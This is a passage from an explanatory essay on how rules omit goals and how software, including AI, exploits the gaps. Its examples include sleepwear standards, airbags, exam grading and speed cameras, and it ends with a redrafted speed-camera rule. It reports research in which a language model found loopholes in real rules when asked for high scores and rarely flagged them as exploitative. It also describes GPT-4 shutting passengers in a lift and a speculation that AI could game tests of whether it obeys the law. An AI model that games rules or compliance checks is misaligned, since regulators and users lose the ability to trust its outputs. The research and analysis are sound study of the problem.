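The team extended the training from ten rounds to 100 on five of the real rules. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, and it kept finding new ones. Like the ban on Tris in pyjamas, the patches often forbade the visible result but did not address its cause, so many later plans used the language of the patches while relying on the same weakness.

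The detailed results are more favorable to patching than this suggests. In the last round, none of the six plans passed for four of the rules, and one of six passed for the fifth. Three of the five rules had reached their highest score by about the twelfth round. By the end, the patches seem to have blocked most of what the model tried. But one rule had accumulated 58 patches, which would take a real regulator years to add, and a rule with so many prohibitions may also block harmless conduct.

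### Whether the model was gaming the rules

An actor is gaming a rule only if it knows the purpose it is defeating. When the team asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. Some of the rest may have been fairly innocent, but the result gives little reason to rely on a model to detect its own gaming.

The wording of the request mattered more. The model often refused when the team told it outright to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when they asked for a high score under the same rules, though its plans used loopholes. So a firm could get such a plan without asking for anything improper, and might not realise that it relied on loopholes.

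### Why success at one task doesn't carry over

A program can apply a bad reading of a rule without error. Each of the 52 speeding programs would presumably issue the same tickets if someone ran it twice on the same drive, so even the program that issues 290 tickets would pass a consistency test.

Comparing independent interpretations would catch that problem, because programmers who disagree have probably found a question the rule doesn't answer. But the comparison misses anything that all the programmers leave out. If every student had ticketed every reading, for example, it would have shown no disagreement.

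An optimiser can find some of those shared gaps, so Liu and colleagues suggest running one on a draft rule. The regulator would still have to judge which gaps matter. The airline amendments, for example, mostly protect the airline's revenue, and a traveller might see no harm in a cheaper ticket.

Making one task easier can also make another harder. The bank's fixed rules settle what counts as a large, risky transaction, but because they don't change, an optimiser can learn to work around them. A customer with a risk score of 0.75 avoids automatic escalation by asking for exactly $1 million. A language model that understood the policy's purpose might escalate the request anyway. But if its decisions also depend on the application's wording, the customer's software can keep rewording the application until the model approves it.

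## Ways to write objectives for rules that software applies

The bank's fixed rules were easy to work around, and its language model changed decisions when researchers reworded a case. Writing a good objective for software therefore takes more than choosing between exact code and a capable language model. Regulators have several methods to avoid omitting goals. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from cases such as medicine caps and airbags, where hindsight makes it easier to see which omissions a method would have caught than what drawbacks it would have had.

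### Pass marks and test populations

Paired pass marks require a product to reach a minimum on each of two competing goals, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a regulator had averaged the two medicine-cap results and required 85 per cent. A cap that kept out 99 per cent of children but could be used by only 71 per cent of adults would pass. It fails under separate marks of 80 per cent for children and 90 per cent for adults.

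In the formal model, an optimiser reduces each unscored goal to its minimum, and a pass mark raises that minimum. The recommendation system that scored only revenue and engagement achieved a total value of 14.1 out of a possible 20. If its designers required at least 4 each for diversity and well-being, the system would still reduce both to exactly 4, but the total would be 19.7. A minimum of 2 for each would give 17.6. Even a roughly chosen pass mark recovers much of the lost value, but the regulator should set it at a level it could accept for every product on the market.

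A rule can set a pass mark for each goal and still set one too low. The 1971 test of child-resistant caps had two marks, and the one for adults was too easy to meet. Two demanding marks can also conflict, as NHTSA found when it considered 30 mph crash tests that had to protect both small women and children. Regulators also can't set a mark for a goal they haven't thought of.

Regulators can base tests on the people a product is most likely to hurt, such as the smallest, the weakest or those closest to the danger. A test with a child dummy against the dashboard would have exposed the fault in early airbags. It's less clear how many lives the later child tests saved, because airbag deaths had nearly disappeared in 1999 models, before manufacturers had to meet those tests. The method also requires a usable stand-in for each group, which NHTSA lacked for older children.

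Regulators can test an automated rule by running it on a set of cases. Ofqual checked its exam model for bias between groups, but the pupils most at risk from it were those ranked lowest in large classes at schools where a few pupils usually failed. Testing the model on a few invented classes of this kind would have revealed its quota of failing grades.

### Limits on side effects

A rule can also forbid making other things worse, which is one of the two remedies in the formal model. If the sleepwear rule had banned poisonous additives, regulators would have had a reason to ask about Tris, though someone would still have had to test the chemical.

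A general limit is much harder to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward doesn't include a penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A programmer could penalise any impact on the surroundings, but the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. An instruction to minimise impact doesn't distinguish between these situations. Limits work better for a short list of named harms, each with a measurable baseline.

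Analyzing countervailing risks means looking for such harms before the rule takes effect. The most useful question is what the easiest way to comply will be, and who will bear the consequences. The easiest way to meet the sleepwear standard was to add a chemical that no agency was responsible for checking, and the easiest way to meet the 48-hour target was to refuse to book appointments ahead.

But an agency can identify a risk and still do nothing about it. In 1984 the Department of Transportation listed ways to make airbags safer for children and required none of them. An agency that wants its rule adopted may also understate the risk. The analysis therefore needs to include a response to each serious danger, published so that outsiders can challenge it.

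### Trial runs

Programmers can test a formula on past cases before using it to decide new ones. Ofqual did this with the 2019 exams, but concentrated on how often the model was right. Before results day in 2020, Ofqual could also have listed every pupil whom the model failed but whose teacher had predicted a pass. NHS Blood and Transplant could have ranked past liver patients with and without the five-year limit, at least roughly, to see who moved down the list because of it.

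Past cases show how people behaved before the rule existed. Those cases would not have revealed that GPs would stop taking advance bookings, because GPs had no reason to do so until the target was introduced. A program that searches for loopholes can expose some reactions of this kind. In the SocioHack experiment, the trained model found the weaknesses behind 61 per cent of later amendments to real rules, though it may have memorised some of them.

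Such a program can find only what its simulation includes. It might find that coating polyester is a cheap way to pass a flame test, but it couldn't find the coating's cancer risk unless the simulation included toxicology. The regulator also has to fix the loopholes the search finds before issuing the rule, because companies can run the same kind of search.

### Revision dates and appeals

Some gaps will remain despite these methods. Officials can find them by monitoring outcomes that the rule's score leaves out, and if the rule has a fixed revision date, someone must act on the results. Economists who study contracts call a similar practice planned renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later.

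A review date needs a consequence if officials miss it. NHS Blood and Transplant monitored its liver scheme closely, but agreed adjustments were delayed for more than five years. A rule that lapses unless officials renew it is harder to neglect, though Thomas Moore found no legal way to write such a rule for the sleepwear exemption.

Monitoring is poor at detecting rare or slow harms. A 10 per cent rise in sleepwear burns, for example, could pass for ordinary year-to-year variation. Companies also build their businesses around the existing rule. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one. Manufacturers of hard-to-open caps stood to lose from a stricter adult test.

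In the meantime, an appeal helps individuals if the person hearing it can override the computed result. Pupils in 2020 had no appeal of this kind. An appeal must also be decided in time. Surgeons can't hold a donated liver while a committee meets, so patients would need to challenge their scores before one becomes available.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Drafters must also decide how much to settle in advance. "Do not exceed 30 mph" is a *rule* in the narrow legal sense, because lawmakers fix what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a *standard*, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable.

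*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort needed to create and use rules and standards. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right content beforehand. Standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to guess how a court will rule and the court has to decide each case. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it.

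The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law applies. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone uses it, it becomes cheaper after *F*/*s* uses. A rule that costs an extra $1 million to draft and saves $50 a case breaks even after 20,000 cases. A law about a busy road would reach that number quickly, while one about a rare industrial accident might never reach it.

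Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard. A rule could set different speed limits for each road, hour and type of weather, and a court could apply a standard crudely. A rule that punishes harmless driving may simply need more detail.

Software makes individual decisions cheap whether the law uses rules or standards, which weakens the cost argument against standards. But an ordinary program can't use the word "reasonable" until a programmer defines it, and doing so turns the standard into a rule, often without the public debate a legislature would have held. The student programmers who automated a speed limit made such decisions.

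A system that learns from examples avoids that step. Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* compares a rule to a brittle "if-then" statement and a standard to a method that generalises from data. It argues that systems could learn standards from past legal decisions, while humans keep the power to make law. Nay founded Norm Ai, so he has a stake in the idea. A learned standard may handle a case its designers never imagined, but people can't read it beforehand to find out what it requires of them.

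In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of how far an interpretation can stray. They told the language model GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly outbreak and an order to stay indoors. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their safety. When told that time had passed, it released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm.

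A higher court could review a court that interpreted a law this way. He and his colleagues point out that the usual ways of training models on written principles include no such review, and no legislative record to show what the drafters meant. They tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. The first revises a rule's wording where reasonable interpreters disagree about it, and the second tells the model which method of interpretation to use. Both made judgements significantly more consistent.

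Consistency is worth having, but rewording a rule until interpreters agree could hide a missing goal that their disagreement would have exposed.

### How courts and customs complete a contract

A buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday probably doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones, or to insist on delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Contracts leave out such possibilities because listing them all would be impossible or too expensive, and because a court couldn't always verify which one had occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so even careful designers should expect gaps.

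They mainly argue that courts and customs add terms to a human worker's contract that neither side wrote down, while the robot has only its reward. Suppose the principal hires a person to carry the boxes and pays her for each one, and the contract doesn't mention vases. She still walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, the principal might charge her, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed.

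Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn, and penalize those actions when choosing what to do. Their paper doesn't test this conjecture. They consider programming in a fixed list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people disapprove of, so predicting condemnation is probably easier than getting a system to act on the prediction. In SocioHack, the model often refused an explicit request to find loopholes but used them readily when the researchers asked for a high score.

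Unwritten terms also have limits among people. Norms fill a gap most reliably when someone can notice the harm, as with a broken vase, and knows whom to blame. Parents couldn't see the Tris in their children's pyjamas.

### Proposals for AI that follows the law

Several legal scholars and computer scientists want to use law to build this outside support into AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Designers could make systems comply with the content of laws, use methods of legal interpretation when instructions are unclear, or borrow legal structures for handling trust and cooperation. The second is the most relevant to omitted goals, because some methods of interpretation rely on a law's purpose as well as its words.

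In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues for starting with law because it has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than a company's own principles and supplies many worked examples to learn from. As evidence that lawyers largely agree about what is legal, he notes that appeal courts uphold more than 90 per cent of US district court decisions. That figure probably overstates agreement, since appeal courts often defer to the trial judge.

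For doubtful cases, Boeglin reproduces a procedure that Cullen O'Keefe suggested in 2022. Under this procedure, an AI system refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an act might be illegal, the system gives a legal adviser, human or AI, all the relevant facts without slanting them. It then weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its user.

This would stop open lawbreaking, but it might not stop gaming. Suppose a plan would earn a company $5 million but carry a one-in-five chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the plan goes ahead. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find new loopholes, some beyond human understanding. It argues that the threat of penalties can't solve this, and that nobody yet knows whether designers can make a system treat the law as a duty. A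 system might also learn to game any test of whether it does.

In 2025 O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a system that follows the letter of the law will look for the closest alternative the wording doesn't forbid, while one that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for. That task "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of teaching machines human values, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

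The dilemma is real, but its second half is overstated. Working out what Congress wanted from medicine caps is easier than working out what is good, because Congress wrote down that adults should be able to use them. Where lawmakers left no such record, working out what they wanted is almost as hard as working out what is good.

Law can also omit the goal that matters. Boeglin accepts that law doesn't always specify how to choose between permitted actions, but argues that AI systems will mostly act for a person or company and can usually leave such choices to that client. This is reasonable when the client is booking a hotel, but less so when the client is a company that profits from the omission. Kolt and colleagues claim less, calling legal compliance a "lower bound" that other safeguards should add to.

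A law-following system that designed pyjamas in 1972 could have chosen Tris, since the flammability standard allowed it and was meant to prevent burns. Sellers also have general duties not to supply dangerous products, and a system that applied those duties might have required toxicity tests first. Its designers would have had to program it to consult more than the flammability standard.

### A speed-camera instruction, rewritten

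Suppose a city can track a car along a road with cameras and sensors, and gives its programmers one instruction: "If a vehicle's speed is above the posted limit, issue a $100 ticket." Applying this to every reading from the drive described in the section on experiments produces 290 tickets. The table shows a first attempt to improve on that instruction. Its figures are invented, and lawmakers would have to choose their own.

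| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Goals | Reduce deaths and injuries from speeding. Treat drivers in the same situation alike. Do not punish brief lapses or measurement errors. If the wording is unclear, use the reading that a driver could have predicted. |
| Offence | Driving more than 5 mph over the limit for at least 10 seconds without a break. All such driving on one day counts as one offence. |
| Limits | Issue no more than one $100 ticket per driver per day. Do not pay the operator by the ticket, or move cameras to raise revenue. |
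| Exceptions | Issue no ticket to emergency vehicles answering a call, or where the speed sign is missing or hidden. |
| Trial | Run the system for six months without fines. Have three teams write the program separately, and settle any differences in public. Include steep hills and sudden changes of limit. |
| Monitoring | Every three months, publish injuries, average speeds and tickets by district, including on nearby roads without cameras. |
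| Revision | Fines end after two years. The city may renew them only if injuries have fallen compared with similar roads, and reviewers find fewer than 2 per cent of a random sample of tickets unjustified. |
| Appeal | A reviewer may cancel a ticket for any good reason, listed or not, and must record it. The driver pays nothing until the reviewer decides. |

The same drive now produces one ticket, for the 20 seconds at 12 mph over the limit. Programmers will turn only part of the table into code. Most of the other entries are instructions for officials to follow before and after the software runs, and the goals help them with cases the code doesn't cover.

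The ban on paying by the ticket reflects a standard result about incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each repair, which gives them a reason to tell customers that cars in good condition need work.

The draft still has a loophole. A driver can go 20 mph over the limit for nine seconds, slow down for one, and repeat. Few people would bother, but a car that controls its own speed could do it easily. The trial should include a program that searches for ways to make fast journeys without getting tickets. The city could fix this loophole by counting a total of 10 seconds of speeding within any five minutes, instead of 10 seconds in a row.

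Other problems will appear only after the rule takes effect. Once drivers know about the 5 mph allowance, many may treat 5 mph over the limit as the new limit. The city could keep the allowance secret, but then drivers couldn't predict which speeds the city would punish. Publishing average speeds would at least show whether the allowance needs to shrink.

### What the additions cost

Each new goal may conflict with others. The allowance for brief lapses protects careful drivers on hills but also excuses some dangerous driving. Conflicts also emerged in an exercise that asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Writing such goals down doesn't reconcile them, so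 somebody has to decide which takes priority, and people who favored the other may reasonably object.

Discretion can bring back the unequal treatment that fixed rules were meant to prevent. Suppose 10 per cent of ticketed drivers in each of two districts have a good excuse, but half of those with an excuse appeal in one district and a fifth in the other. Even if the reviewer is fair, 5 per cent of ticketed drivers escape the fine in the first district and 2 per cent in the second. The random sample in the redraft would reveal some of the excuses that nobody raised. If reviewers keep accepting the same excuse, the city can make it a written exception that applies to everyone. Neither measure removes a reviewer's prejudice, although recorded reasons make it easier to detect.

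Delay may be the most serious drawback when a rule saves lives. By NHTSA's figures, airbags had caused about 3 confirmed deaths for every 100 lives they had saved by early 2000. Even if better tests had prevented all of those deaths, the delay would have done more harm than good if it had led to more deaths than the tests prevented. Many of the dead were children, and some people would give these deaths extra weight because the government had required the device that caused them, which is a reason to accept some delay but not an unlimited one.

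An official can take an afternoon to ask what the cheapest way to comply would be, while a new crash-test dummy may take years to develop. If the likely harm is small or reversible, regulators can issue a rule with an early revision date and finish the slower tests while it is in force. With software, they can run a new formula alongside the old one and use only the old one's results for decisions until they have compared the two. If the new formula is better, though, the people it would help have to wait until the comparison ends.
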